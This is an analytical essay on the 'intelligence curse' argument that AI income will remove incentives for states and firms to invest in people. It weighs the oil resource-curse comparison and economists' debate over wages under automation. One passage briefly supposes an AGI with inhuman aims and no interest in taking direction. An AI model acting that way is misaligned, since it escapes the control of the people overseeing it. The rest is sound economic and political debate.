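# The Intelligence Curse: its critics and the authors' replies

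## What The Intelligence Curse claims and how the debate began

The intelligence curse is the claim that powerful actors who earn their income from artificial intelligence will lose their incentive to invest in people. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made the claim most fully in April 2025 in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of seven chapters. The name adapts the resource curse, the disputed finding that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to have slower growth, worse government or less democracy. A government that can fund itself from oil has little reason to build schools for people it does not need to tax. Drago and Laine (2025) argue that governments and companies funded by AI would have even less reason to invest in people.

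The Intelligence Curse defines powerful actors as states, companies and bureaucracies that command large resources. A rentier state lives mainly on income from a resource rather than on taxing its citizens' work. For artificial general intelligence (AGI), the paper uses OpenAI's definition, "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Much of the argument requires something stronger, which the paper calls labour-replacing AI. Such AI does the vast majority of paid tasks, including physical ones, so much better or more cheaply than people that human work at those tasks has almost no market value. A system could meet OpenAI's definition and still leave a good deal of paid work to people.

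### From one essay to a series

Laine, who posts online as L Rudolf L, opened the exchange on 28 December 2024 with *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (L Rudolf L, 2024), which disputes the common remark that money will not matter once AGI exists. Laine counts factories, data centres and software as capital, along with the money that buys them, and argues that AI's main economic effect is to make capital a substitute for labour in more and more kinds of work. Talent is surprisingly hard to buy today because outstanding people are rare and hard to recognise, and many of them care more about their work than about pay. This is partly why the Wright brothers, with the resources of a bicycle shop, beat Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt to fly. By contrast, an AI that does research can be copied for anyone who can afford the chips. Money would then buy results more easily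 than ever, while people without it would have lost the main thing they had to sell, which is their labour.

Laine worried more about a frozen society than about poverty. In such a society, whoever held capital when labour-replacing AI arrived would keep a permanent advantage, and nobody could rise from outside. On poverty, Laine estimated that if American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to foreigners, that wealth would have to double 16 times, a roughly 70,000-fold rise, for the gift to reach $500,000 for every person on Earth. This would not take long in an economy that doubled every few months. Many readers thought the essay was about money or inequality between people, but Laine later added a note saying the main point was that AI makes people less important to production, and so weakens society's incentive to care about them.

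The first replies came within two weeks. Tabarrok answered Laine by name in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* (2025), published on the blog Maximum Progress on 9 January 2025. Tabarrok's second post, *What About The Horses?* (2025), published on 6 February, addressed the most common response, that engines had permanently put horses out of work.

Drago joined in the same January with *The Intelligence Curse*, a post whose title the series later took. Drago wanted to name Laine's idea and build the evidence for it. The comparison with oil states comes from this post, as does a much darker forecast of a few extraordinarily rich players and mass poverty for everyone else. Drago put the chance of AGI within one to twenty years at more than 90%, and expected the outcome to be locked in between one and five years after AI that beats people at most economic activity became widely available. Drago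 had earlier worked with friends to get leading experts to agree on how to govern AI by 2030, and complained that the economic part of the result amounted to admitting that nobody knew what to do.

The joint series appeared on 24 April 2025. In *The Intelligence Curse*, the forum post announcing it, L Rudolf L (2025) described most of the content as new and the earlier writing as heavily reworked. Drago's January post now opens with a notice that it is out of date. The early critics were therefore answering a version that the authors have since revised and in places softened. For example, in January Drago wrote that rentier states bring abject poverty "in most cases" to all but the few who control the income; in April Drago and Laine wrote "in many cases".

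Drago has since co-founded the company Workshop Labs. Drago discussed the essays and the company's privacy-preserving approach to AI in *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)*, a September 2025 episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast.

### Why powerful actors care about people

Drago and Laine start from the view that powerful actors do not look after people out of kindness, and they give two other reasons why these actors do so.

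The first is that people yield a return, usually as taxes or profits. A state can tax only what people produce, so it can raise rates only so far before it needs more productive citizens to increase its revenue. That gives it a motive to provide schools, roads, reliable courts and a safety net for people who take risks. Companies do the same when skills are scarce. Technology firms in Silicon Valley have offered free meals and laundry on top of large salaries to keep employees from leaving.

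The second reason is that people can affect who holds power, by voting or by posing a credible threat to a regime.

Labour-replacing AI would remove the first reason almost by definition. Removing the second takes a further argument, which much of the later dispute is about. Laine made part of that argument in December, saying that a state has to listen when an important industry strikes or part of the army threatens a coup, but would no longer have to if AI ran both the economy and the military. Drago and Laine add that AI would let rulers detect nearly all serious threats early, and that cheap autonomous drones could defeat an armed uprising. Because none of this takes away anyone's vote, the argument for democracies depends on the claim that elections and laws will also fail once the people who rely on them have lost their economic importance.

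### The argument in five premises

Drago and Laine do not number their steps, but the argument comes to this:

1. AI will replace most human labour.
2. People will then lose most of their bargaining power.
3. Income from AI will give powerful actors the incentives that oil income gives to the rulers of rentier states.
4. In the long run, institutions follow those incentives.
5. Powerful actors will therefore neglect or disempower most people, unless somebody changes the incentives.

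To support premise 1, Drago and Laine describe a process they call pyramid replacement. Large office-based firms have many junior employees and few senior ones. If an AI system did a junior employee's work 20% faster and 10% better for $10,000 a year, a saving of at least 80%, most firms would gradually cut staff from the bottom up. They would stop hiring juniors, use a recession or a bad quarter to announce layoffs, and repeat the pattern one level higher with each new generation of AI. Firms that held back would lose to their competitors. Eventually some companies would have no human employees at all, which Drago and Laine label their most speculative point. They expect regulation, unions, high costs and sceptical managers to slow the process, and manual work to last until robots improve. They also quote the economist Matthew Barnett, who puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence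 at about one in three by 2045, which suggests a serious risk rather than the default outcome, and at two in three by 2125.

Premise 2 follows from the two reasons above, plus the claim that exceptional people would lose their leverage along with ordinary workers. Much social change has come from people who began without power and gained it through outstanding work, and Drago and Laine expect AI to close most of those routes. An investment fund, for instance, might pay for hundreds of AI-run start-ups without looking for a single human founder. They think politics may be among the least affected routes, since most people will probably want a human in the job.

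In premise 3, Drago and Laine compare AI with oil because advanced AI takes immense capital to develop, a handful of companies and states will probably control it, and those who profit from it will not need a productive population to get paid. A common objection is that people will always want human teachers. They reply that parents may well want them, but the state will have lost its incentive to fund the schools. They say the curse will be taking hold if states come to draw as large a share of their revenue from AI companies as oil states draw from oil. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average government's revenue across the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine think AI would be worse than oil because it does not run out, which would give rulers less reason to diversify, and because it could replace the soldiers and officials whose support even an oil state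 needs.

The argument depends most on premise 4, which has the least direct evidence behind it. Drago and Laine accept that cultures and governments have inertia and that incentives do not determine what happens. But they argue that selection pressure, the competition that weeds out states or firms which ignore their incentives, eventually prevails. They take the mechanism from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 paper by McInnes and colleagues on how rivalry limits the forms a state can take. A new technology widens the range of possible societies, rivalry eliminates the ones too weak to survive, and the survivors may be better or worse to live in than what came before. Bronze was scarce, so it armed only a small elite in chariots, who dominated everyone else. Iron could arm a large part of the population, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. If the argument is right, labour-replacing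 AI would concentrate power as bronze did. The example makes the mechanism plausible but does not show how fast it works, and a pressure that takes centuries would matter much less to anyone deciding policy now.

The authors consider three ways AI might end this kind of competition and rely on none of them. Great abundance would ease it, but they see no natural limit to rivalry or greed. A single winner could stop it, but everyone else would have no recourse if that winner turned out to be corrupt. The authors would welcome better tools for cooperation, though they do not expect them in time.

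In the best case under premise 5, Drago and Laine picture something like a richer, more unequal and more static Norway, where everybody lives well but hardly anyone can change anything. In a worse case, the owners of AI become a permanent aristocracy. In the worst case, humans go extinct after a long period in which institutions put AI power ahead of human welfare. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, does not reassure them much, because the money would have to come largely from taxes on AI companies, and a state that imposed those taxes might fall behind its rivals.

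Drago and Laine expect all of this to happen by default if nobody intervenes, but they reject the view that it is inevitable. In January, Drago had already written that people in healthy democracies could vote their way out, but doubted that governments were ready. One democracy that shared its AI wealth well would therefore not refute them, which makes their claim more reasonable but also harder to test. It is still bolder than what some scholars claim about similar dangers. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) examines a future in which human-level AGI concentrates the world economy and destroys democratic institutions, and treats it as a tail risk, an extreme and unlikely outcome.

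### The proposed remedy

Drago and Laine summarise their remedy as "avert, diffuse, democratise". They would avert catastrophes with technical defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, securing old software and making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. They value these defences for their own sake, but also because a disaster caused by AI would lead to calls to put the technology under one authority, which they think is the most likely way to trigger the curse. They would diffuse AI by favouring tools that make people more productive over agents that replace them, and later by giving individuals AI systems fitted to their own judgement and knowledge, which would earn income for them. They would democratise institutions through campaign finance and anti-corruption reform, faster courts and legislatures, and preparation for sharing AI wealth, for example through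 a public fund with stakes in highly automated companies. They admit that technology that augments people will only delay their replacement, but they want the delay to give more people time to gain ownership of part of the AI economy and governments time to adapt.

### Where the critics disagree

Tabarrok disputes premise 2, the step from automation to lost bargaining power, because he denies that AGI would make human labour worthless. The objections to premise 3, the oil comparison, are mostly short comments on LessWrong, a discussion forum where both authors posted their essays. One commenter rejects the standard account of the resource curse. Another doubts that an AI company could live on rents, since it would have to spend everything it had to keep ahead of stronger or cheaper models. A third thinks that an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent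 Moon Ownership*, is aimed partly at Laine's and relies too heavily on the hope that the wealthy will be generous to distant strangers. Alexander's argument bears on premise 5, because most people might not end up neglected if the wealthy were that generous.

Other commenters on the forum worry more about AI that nobody can control, or about an AI-assisted coup. They think either would probably come before slow economic pressures had much effect, so they disagree with the authors about what to work on first. A few commenters are more pessimistic than the authors and accept the premises but doubt the remedy, arguing that democracy itself has depended on armies and economies that needed large numbers of people.

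## Does wealth from AI work like wealth from oil?

The oil comparison begins with where governments get their money. Drago and Laine report that oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, while mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). Such a government has a financial interest only in the wells, trucks and ports that bring the resource to market. In the average OECD state, corporate taxes supply just 11.5% of revenue. Drago and Laine expect them to take over from income tax as AI replaces workers, because AI companies and the firms that use AI would be the ones still making money.

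The same figures show a weakness in the comparison. Norway and the DRC depend on resources to about the same degree, yet Norway has the second-highest score in the world on the Human Development Index, which combines income, health and education, and a public fund worth more than $300,000 per person. In the DRC, an estimated 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Part of the gap arises because a third of the DRC's budget is very little money per person. But the share of revenue from resources only measures how exposed a government is to the incentive, which is not enough to predict how it will respond. Drago and Laine also mention the DRC's $24 trillion of untapped minerals, but this is even weaker evidence because those minerals have not yet produced revenue.

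Drago's January post gave a second reason for likening AI to oil, this time from an employer's point of view. A company that bought laptops for its analysts still needed the analysts, because nobody could give a laptop a task in plain English. Drago expects employers to buy intelligence from AI the way drivers buy petrol, as a standard input of known quality, rather than interview ten candidates and gamble on the best one. This helps to explain why firms would stop hiring, which is premise 1, but it does not show what a government would do with the proceeds. Showing that requires evidence about how rulers treat people whose taxes they don't need.

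### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Scholars have long disagreed about what rulers of oil states do with the income. Rentier state theory predicts that they will buy political calm with generous welfare, while several formal models predict that a small elite will keep the income and leave everybody else poor. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose 2023 article Drago and Laine quote at length, point out that both happen.

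Their examples are Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each had resource rents of slightly more than $8,000 per head between 1995 and 2014, and each had an autocrat who took power in the 1970s and ruled for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, far below the Middle Eastern average of 32. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109 over the same period. The comparison favors Oman somewhat, because it had exported oil since 1967, while Equatorial Guinea began pumping large amounts only in the mid-1990s. Even so, after fifteen years of oil money, Equatorial Guinea's rate was still above the average of 89 for sub-Saharan Africa, most of which was poorer.

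Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats that rulers faced. In their account, rulers want above all to stay in power, and to enrich themselves as far as that allows. Welfare earns an oil state little, and an educated population may cause political trouble, so rulers provide welfare mainly when they fear a revolt that could overthrow them. Oman's rulers feared this in the 1960s and 1970s, when left-wing insurgents were fighting them in the province of Dhofar. When Eibl and Hertog tested the idea on data from many countries, they found that such threats led to better welfare only where the state had oil to pay for it and the rebels wanted to take over the central government.

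Drago and Laine accept this explanation but argue that it would not protect people under AI, for three reasons. First, fear does not remove a ruler's incentive to neglect people, so the curse remains. Second, a regime that gives in to its people can return to repression later. Third, AI would remove the fear, because surveillance and drones would leave a revolt little chance of success.

The first reason concerns definitions and would matter little to an Omani parent. The second is possible, but welfare in Oman improved for about four decades, which is evidence against it. The third matters most, and it has nothing to do with oil. If AI does make revolt hopeless, autocrats who live on AI income would have less reason to be generous than Oman's rulers had, and the comparison with oil would understate the danger. If it does not, Oman remains a plausible model for what an autocrat who feared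 revolt would do. Whether rulers would buy peace anyway, because welfare had become so cheap, is a separate question. Drago and Laine conclude that democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse.

### Objections on LessWrong

In forum comments, readers of the January post and the April series raised several objections to the comparison between AI and oil, without developing them fully. Most of the comments are a paragraph or two long.

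One commenter on the January post argued that nobody could live off AI as a sheikh lives off oil. Oil is already in the ground, its owner knows roughly what it is worth, and digging deeper does not produce a better kind. An AI company must spend everything it has on staying ahead of competitors who are always trying to build something stronger or cheaper. The commenter worried that companies in such a race might care even less about ordinary people than a comfortable rentier would, and might want the potato field that someone relies on to get through the winter.

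The essays contain a partial answer. Drago and Laine expect a few AI companies to sell to every other business and so collect rents from the whole economy, and they think the same few companies will probably control each new model. They give little evidence that these companies could keep rivals out. If rivals could enter, competition would push the price of AI down towards its cost, but rents would then go to whoever owned the things that AI needs and competitors cannot easily copy. Drago and Laine name land, energy and computing power among the assets that would keep their value. A state could tax the owners of power stations and data centres and still not need workers. The objection is therefore good against the picture of AI companies as idle rentiers, but weaker against premise 3, which requires only that public revenue stop depending on people's work.

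*Compute Curse*, an April 2026 LessWrong post that its author labels "romantic speculation", applies the resource curse to computing power. It draws on Dutch disease, in which a booming industry pulls money and workers away from the rest of the economy. The post argues that cheap computing has drawn talent into software and away from fields such as biotechnology and materials science, and has rewarded companies for shipping bloated programs instead of careful ones. The author then raises the same difficulty, that countries find oil but have to make computer chips. The difference matters because much of the harm in oil states comes from the money being unearned, which encourages people to fight over it and weakens the link between effort and reward. The author replies that any civilisation like ours would find steady growth in computing power hard to avoid.

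That answer may be right about humanity as a whole, but each company or government still has to pay for the research and factories behind its growth, as the January commenter said. *Compute Curse* also concerns a different harm. It calls Drago and Laine's argument "compelling" and places the harm they describe after the arrival of AGI, whereas the compute curse is supposed to be distorting research and education already. The post also cites *The Generalized Dutch Disease*, a February 2026 piece on the blog Policy Tensor about how spending on computing makes American manufacturing less competitive. The two posts extend the economic side of the resource curse to AI without testing whether governments lose interest in their citizens.

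Another reader of the January post objected that AGI might be a powerful actor with inhuman aims and no interest in taking direction, rather than a resource. Drago replied that the claim was about AGI creating incentives "quite similar to the resource curse", not about it literally behaving like a resource. Drago also expected companies and states to try hard to build systems that obey them, partly because a system that refused to help concentrate power would be hard to sell to its likely corporate buyers.

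The reply clears up a misunderstanding, but it also limits the argument in two ways. First, the intelligence curse now depends on people keeping control of AI, since an AI with its own aims would create a different problem. Second, if AI and oil share only an incentive, then the history of oil states is evidence only about how rulers respond to that incentive, and their responses have ranged from Norway's to Equatorial Guinea's.

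A commenter on the April series rejected the standard account of the resource curse altogether and added that Norway and the DRC differ in too many ways for a useful comparison. With so many differences, the two cases cannot show that institutions were the cause, as the textbook explanation holds when it says that Norway had good ones and the DRC did not. In reply, Laine asked what the correct explanation was, and Drago posted passages from three scholars who treat the curse as a problem of incentives.

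The fullest of these comes from the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, who argued in 1997 that the source of a state's revenue shapes what kind of state it becomes, so countries that depend on the same export develop similar governments. Miguel Centeno, also writing in 1997, supplied historical cases. War pushed the early English state to tax its people and build an administration to do so, because it had few other sources of money. Nineteenth-century Peru could sell guano, bird droppings that Europe used as fertiliser, so it abolished one of its main taxes in 1855 and put off modernising the rest. In Chile, nitrate and iodine provided half of state revenue by 1900, and the state grew without having to confront the country's extreme inequality. In 2002 the historian Frederick Cooper described African oil states as "spigot" economies, because oil needs few workers, many of them foreign,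 and whoever controls the tap collects the rent.

These works make the mechanism more believable than a bare comparison of Norway and the DRC. Peru is especially useful to the authors because it shows a government loosening its ties to taxpayers after the money arrived. But the passages do not answer the complaint about method, because they too are histories of particular countries that differ in many ways. Drago also noted that Karl's argument has nearly 5,000 citations, which is a measure of influence. Karl expects countries that share an export to develop similar states, except where a country had already built a capable state before the export began. That exception matters a great deal here because the countries where the leading AI companies are based built their states long ago.

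A reader had made much the same point in January without drawing on Karl. Many of the failed rentier states were poor or badly organised before they found the resource, and it is easier to keep people poor than to take away an income they already have. Similarly, it is easier for a government not to build a school than to close an existing one to a generation.

This may be the most important difference between oil and AI for readers in rich countries, and the authors have no direct reply to it. The closest is Laine's response to another commenter, who had called economic effects weak and slow. Laine replied that selection pressure works faster when everything else changes faster, and that its results often appear suddenly in a crisis, as when the world wars rapidly changed how states were organised. Laine added that rulers who can see where things are heading may also act early. The commenter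 answered that all of this would help coups, propaganda and lobbying at least as much. Laine's argument also has a gap, because a crisis that speeds up change could expand the welfare state as easily as shrink it.

### How solid is the resource curse?

Drago and Laine write that resource-rich countries "do tend to end up with worse institutions and governance". Economists and political scientists disagree about this more than the quotation suggests.

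In *The Elusive Curse of Oil* (2009), the economists Michael Alexeev and Robert Conrad challenged both halves of the claim. Earlier studies had often measured growth from around 1970, after many producers had already become rich from oil. Growth in such countries will look slow even if oil left them better off. Alexeev and Conrad instead compared income levels across countries, and found that oil and minerals had on balance helped long-term growth.

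The evidence that oil damages institutions is also disputed. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Is the Resource Curse a Myth?* (2016) explains the statistical problem, using corruption as the example. Researchers usually compare countries with similar GDP, because richer countries tend to be less corrupt. If oil makes a country richer but has no effect on corruption, the oil country will be more corrupt than a country that reached the same GDP through clean and competent government. A study that holds GDP constant will then seem to show that oil causes corruption, even though the oil country would have been just as corrupt, and poorer, without oil.

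The half about institutions matters much more to Drago and Laine than the half about growth, because they expect AI to produce enormous wealth. If oil gives a country's existing government more money without making it better or worse, then by analogy AI income would do the same. That would be grim for people under bad governments, but it would not be a curse on everyone.

A third challenge is that the link between oil and autocracy may be regional. Benjamin Smith and David Waldner reviewed the research on oil and democracy in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021) and found large differences between regions and a good deal of evidence against any general effect. Their own analysis traces the apparent worldwide pattern to particular historical events in the Middle East and North Africa, a region with many oil producers and many autocracies. If they are right, rents could still have had the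 effect that Karl and Centeno describe in some countries, but Drago and Laine could not use the overall correlation to predict what happens by default.

### Countries that were democratic before the oil

The April series relies on a 2019 study by the economists Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which accounts for differences between countries much better than a comparison of Norway and the DRC does. Masi and Ricciuti compared each country that discovered oil with a weighted mix of other countries whose level of democracy had followed a similar path before the discovery, and checked whether the two diverged afterward. Most of the countries that found oil became less democratic, but those that were already relatively democratic did not.

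This result appears in a part of the argument that Drago and Laine added between January and April. Drago's original post named two broad kinds of solution, better government and technology that keeps people economically relevant, but left the details for later. A footnote suggested that Norway's model might work and Oman's would not. The April chapter has a full section on breaking the resource curse and softens the wording about how often such states leave their people in poverty. It also drops a line from January that described human beings as the fuel AGI would displace, as coal had displaced wood.

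The new section describes two ways a state can escape the curse. The first is to diversify its economy so that it needs its people again, as Saudi Arabia has tried to do under its Vision 2030 plan, while also reforming its treatment of women. Drago and Laine doubt that this would happen with AI, which, unlike oil, does not run out. The second is good government. Their example is Norway, though they also quote a warning from the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, a former adviser to the finance ministry. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and working courts, well before it found oil. Drago and Laine call this path "narrow and ever-shrinking", noting that freedom declined worldwide in 2024 for the nineteenth year in a row.

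Masi and Ricciuti's finding supports the remedy in The Intelligence Curse, because it suggests that strengthening democracy before the money arrives would protect people, but it also counts against the forecast. To avoid harm, a country needed a relatively high level of democracy, which is a less demanding condition than resembling Norway and one that many rich countries would meet. On the oil evidence alone, an established democracy would avoid harm by default.

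Drago and Laine can reply that oil never made Norwegians unnecessary to their state. About 70% of its revenue still came from other sources, and it still needed people to staff its ministries, army and hospitals. Labour-replacing AI would end the state's dependence on its people, so democracies that survived oil might not survive AI. This reply is fair and may be correct, but it also weakens the support oil gives premise 3. If AI is so different from oil that Norway's success is weak evidence, then Equatorial Guinea's failure is weaker evidence too. Anyone who sets the good cases aside has to argue from the effects of AI itself, above all whether people would lose their bargaining power and whether elections would still restrain governments if they did.

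A blogger made a more ambitious attempt to explain the good cases, sorting 122 windfalls, from Peruvian guano to Danish pharmaceuticals, into 74 failures, 32 successes and 10 borderline cases, with six small countries set apart. The blogger theorises that the gains go to a leader's family unless the society is "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), which here means that people trust strangers and impersonal offices. Of the 32 successes, 26 are WEIRD. The blogger finds no real exceptions and concludes that most Western countries will share the gains from AI.

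However, the result depends heavily on how the countries are sorted. Saudi Arabia and Qatar count as successes that fit the theory because their citizens supposedly form one extended family. Argentina, which was among the world's richest countries in 1913, counts as less WEIRD after about 1910 to 1920 because it became corrupt, so its category is partly based on the outcome it is meant to predict. Guyana is listed as a failure, with a note that it is too early to tell. The successes include Canada and its province Alberta as separate entries, along with tax havens such as Jersey and Monaco that have little in common with an oil state. The list is still roughly consistent with Masi and Ricciuti's conclusion that countries with strong institutions have handled windfalls well. But it cannot show that family structure was the reason, since those countries were mostly richer and more democratic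 to begin with.

AI may bring an ordinary resource curse to some poor countries. In *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development*, Rethink Priorities expects AI to increase demand for critical minerals, many of which lie in fragile states, and warns that this may entrench the elites who live off the minerals. That risk does not depend on AI resembling oil or replacing anyone's labour. The DRC's government, for example, could receive more mining income even if its people's work were worth the same as it is now.

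## Would human labour keep its bargaining power?

Premise 2 is that people will lose most of their bargaining power once AI has replaced most of their labour. The debate about it often treats having a job, earning a good wage and having leverage over rulers as the same thing. But someone could have a job that pays too little to live on, or earn good money and still have no leverage because the state would hardly be affected if everyone like them stopped working. Economists have argued mostly about jobs and wages, but the intelligence curse requires only the loss of leverage.

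### Two hundred years of automation

Tabarrok's January 2025 reply to Laine starts from the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. Tabarrok puts it at 50 to 60% for at least 200 years. Machines now do almost everything people did for a living in 1800, yet workers still receive about half of what the economy produces. So a convincing argument that AI will automate most of today's tasks is not enough to show that labour's share will fall to zero.

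Tabarrok argues that four effects offset the loss of tasks to machines. Automation makes goods cheaper, which leaves people with money to spend on things that still take human work. When machines took over farming, families spent less on food and more on textiles and cars, and those industries hired more workers. Automation also makes investment more profitable, so each worker gets more equipment. Computers replaced the clerks who did sums by hand, but made secretaries and engineers more productive. Some new machines only replace older equipment, as tractors replaced horse-drawn ploughs, which raises incomes without displacing anyone. Finally, automation creates new tasks, partly because inventors can profit by finding uses for workers who have become cheap to hire.

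The labour share has been less steady than Tabarrok suggests. He attributes its apparent decline since the 1990s to a failure to count benefits such as health insurance and pensions. But the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts employers' contributions to benefits, and its measure of the labour share in non-farm businesses still fell from above 60% around 2000 to the mid-50s by 2025. The fall is modest and began long before today's AI, so it weakens Tabarrok's explanation more than the general point that workers have kept a large share of income.

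The bigger difficulty with relying on history is that displaced workers could always find other work as demand shifted to other industries and new tasks appeared, because there was plenty that machines could not do. Labour-replacing AI would by definition be able to do most of the new tasks as well. The historical record is good evidence against panic over AI that automates half of today's tasks, but much weaker evidence about AI that can do nearly all of them.

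Tabarrok argues that workers have already faced fully general competitors, namely other people. Over three centuries, population growth, cities and better transport brought tens or hundreds of millions more workers into the same labour markets. Less skilled workers competed with people who were better at every task, and their incomes still rose. In January, Tabarrok attributed this rise to comparative advantage. In February he withdrew that explanation and said the main reason was that technology and capital had grown faster than the supply of workers.

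### What comparative advantage guarantees

Comparative advantage is the principle that a less productive party can still gain from trade by doing the work for which it gives up the least other output. Suppose an hour of computing yields either 10 reports or 10 translations, while an hour of human work yields either 1 report or 5 translations. The computer is better at both, but it gives up a whole report for every translation, while the human gives up only a fifth of one. An hour of human translation frees half an hour of computing, which is enough for five more reports, so the human still has useful work to do.

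The pay depends on the price of computing:

| Price of an hour of computing | Cost of a computer's translation | Most a human can earn in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.05 |
| $50 | $5 | $25 |

The human has the same skills and the same comparative advantage in both rows, but only the second wage would be enough to live on at today's prices. At the first wage, a sixteen-hour day would earn 80 cents. If computing were that cheap, other things might become cheaper too, so five cents might buy more than it does now. But growing food would still take land, which people can't copy as they copy software.

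Vasco Grilo reposted Tabarrok's essay on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, where the short replies mostly concern this gap between having work and being able to live on it. Nathan Young wrote that comparative advantage guarantees work but not enough to eat, and asked why there are fewer horses than there used to be. Another commenter pointed out that AGI could make human labour practically worthless without being free, as long as it was easy to scale up and cost less than keeping a person alive.

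Charles Dillon develops the objection most fully in *On Comparative Advantage & AGI*. Comparative advantage determines who should do which task to maximise output, but not what anyone earns. Dillon notes that some people with cognitive disabilities would already earn far less than the minimum wage in an open market, and argues that everyone would be in that position next to sufficiently capable AI. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, a LessWrong post, adds that comparative advantage does not determine the number of jobs either.

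Grilo agreed that the point was mathematically correct but did not accept it as a forecast. Chess engines cost far less than the best human players and easily beat them, yet those players still have jobs. Dillon replied that Grilo was really doubting how capable and cheap AI would become, and that comparative advantage added nothing to the argument. Dillon's reply seems right. The chess example shows that people will sometimes pay for a human even when a machine is better, but professional chess supports very few people.

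### The comparison with horses

Horses are the obvious example of a workforce that technology made redundant. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that the American horse population had fallen 70% from its peak by 1950 and 85% by 1960. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Tabarrok's follow-up noted that horses had benefited from the first steam engines and trains, which made their work more productive, and lost out only when engines took over the remaining jobs.

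Tabarrok's February essay gives three reasons why people would do better than horses did. The first is that people and AI are not perfect substitutes. Two workers are perfect substitutes only if one is more productive than the other by the same ratio at every task. Tabarrok thinks engines were roughly a hundred times better than horses at everything horses did. AI might be worth a thousand software engineers but only two economists, in which case people could specialise in work where AI's advantage is smaller. Even people with and without college degrees are imperfect substitutes, according to research on wages.

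But imperfect substitution does not protect wages by itself. In the worked example, an hour of computing is worth ten human hours of report-writing and only two of translation, yet the human still earns just five cents when computing is cheap. Tabarrok concedes a version of this point, that more AI would help people produce more but could make their products so plentiful that prices fell faster than output rose.

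The second reason is that people can use new technology and horses cannot. A farmer with a tractor grows enough to prosper even though food is cheap. This explains a great deal about the past, but it depends on people still adding something the machine needs. In *You are not a horse*, the economist Brian Albrecht makes the related complaint that pessimists assume AI will become a perfect substitute for people when they need to show it.

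Tabarrok's third reason is that humans own the AI and will spend part of the proceeds on things other humans make, such as restaurant meals, health care and handmade luxuries. Horses, by contrast, owned nothing. But the owners would be only the people who hold the shares. Everybody else would depend on what those owners chose to buy, which is close to the situation Drago and Laine fear.

Tabarrok admits that higher wages are not guaranteed. He describes a bad case, which he considers unlikely, in which fairly expensive robots with human-like intelligence replace many workers without adding much to growth. In the exchange between Young and Grilo, Young treated this admission as fatal to Tabarrok's argument, while Grilo focused on how likely low wages were and whether people would be worse off overall. Judging that likelihood requires a model of what sets wages once AI can do almost everything.

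### Wages tied to the price of computing

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) offers one in *We Won't be Missed*. He mentions The Intelligence Curse in passing, as one of several exercises in imagining a world with AGI, and does not test its political claims. In his model, computers can eventually do every kind of work, including physical work through machines, and the supply of computing grows without limit. Even then, automating everything might not be worthwhile. An AI therapist, for example, might need so much computing that a human therapist would be cheaper.

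Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or moving goods, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Supplementary work might include crafts, hospitality and design. If AI did half the kinds of bottleneck work and people did the rest, the AI half would grow with the supply of computing while the human half stayed the same size, and growth would stall. AI therefore ends up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work, even where people have a comparative advantage. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

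Once AI does the same work as a person, the cost of the computing sets the wage. In Restrepo's notation, the wage for a skill approaches

*W = A × CEU*

where *CEU* is the amount of computing needed to replace a worker at the most computationally demanding task that the skill covers, and *A* is what one unit of computing adds to output. The translator above earns the value of half an hour of computing for the same reason. People in the remaining human-only jobs earn less than this ceiling, because at a higher wage it would pay to automate them.

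The consequences for the labour share are severe. If *H* is the computing equivalent of all human skill and *Q* is the economy's supply of computing, then labour's share of income can be no larger than

*H / (Q + H)*

which falls towards zero as *Q* grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second, that the world's computers can perform about 10^21, and that they might one day reach 10^54. At the higher brain estimate, eight billion people come to about 10^28, a vanishing part of that distant total. But the same figures put today's computers far below humanity's combined brainpower, so the model describes where the economy is heading without showing that it will get there soon.

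Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages would be higher than before AGI. If some workers withdrew to a zone without AI and worked the old way, they would produce as much as they used to. A competitive economy that uses them efficiently must therefore get at least that much from their work, and pay them for it. This reasoning applies to workers as a group, and some could still lose badly. If the pace of automation depended on better algorithms rather than more computing, pay for a skill would drop suddenly when AI learned the last task that only people with that skill could do.

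The reasoning also requires computing and human skill to be the only scarce resources. A zone without AI would have to outbid AI companies for land and energy. Restrepo replies that AGI would help expand the supply of both, and that even if it did not, wages and income from land combined would rise. That is much less reassuring for tenants than for landowners.

### Do economists expect wages to fall?

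Drago and Laine write that economists who take AI seriously seem to conclude that wages will fall. They cite modelling by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages "plummet" by default, though their caption also mentions a scenario in which wages recover after a sharp drop. They also cite Matthew Barnett's three reasons for expecting low pay: a large number of AI workers could make capital scarce relative to labour, landowners could take a growing share of output, and people must earn enough to eat, while the cost of AI has no such minimum.

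Other economists who take full automation just as seriously disagree about wages. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Philip Trammell finds that almost every model predicts much higher output and a much lower share of income for labour. Wages depend on both, so they could rise or fall. He argues that if a robot could do a job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity, that kilowatt-hour would produce valuable goods, so power companies could charge a lot for it. This is his reply to the common argument that nobody would then hire a person at a decent wage.

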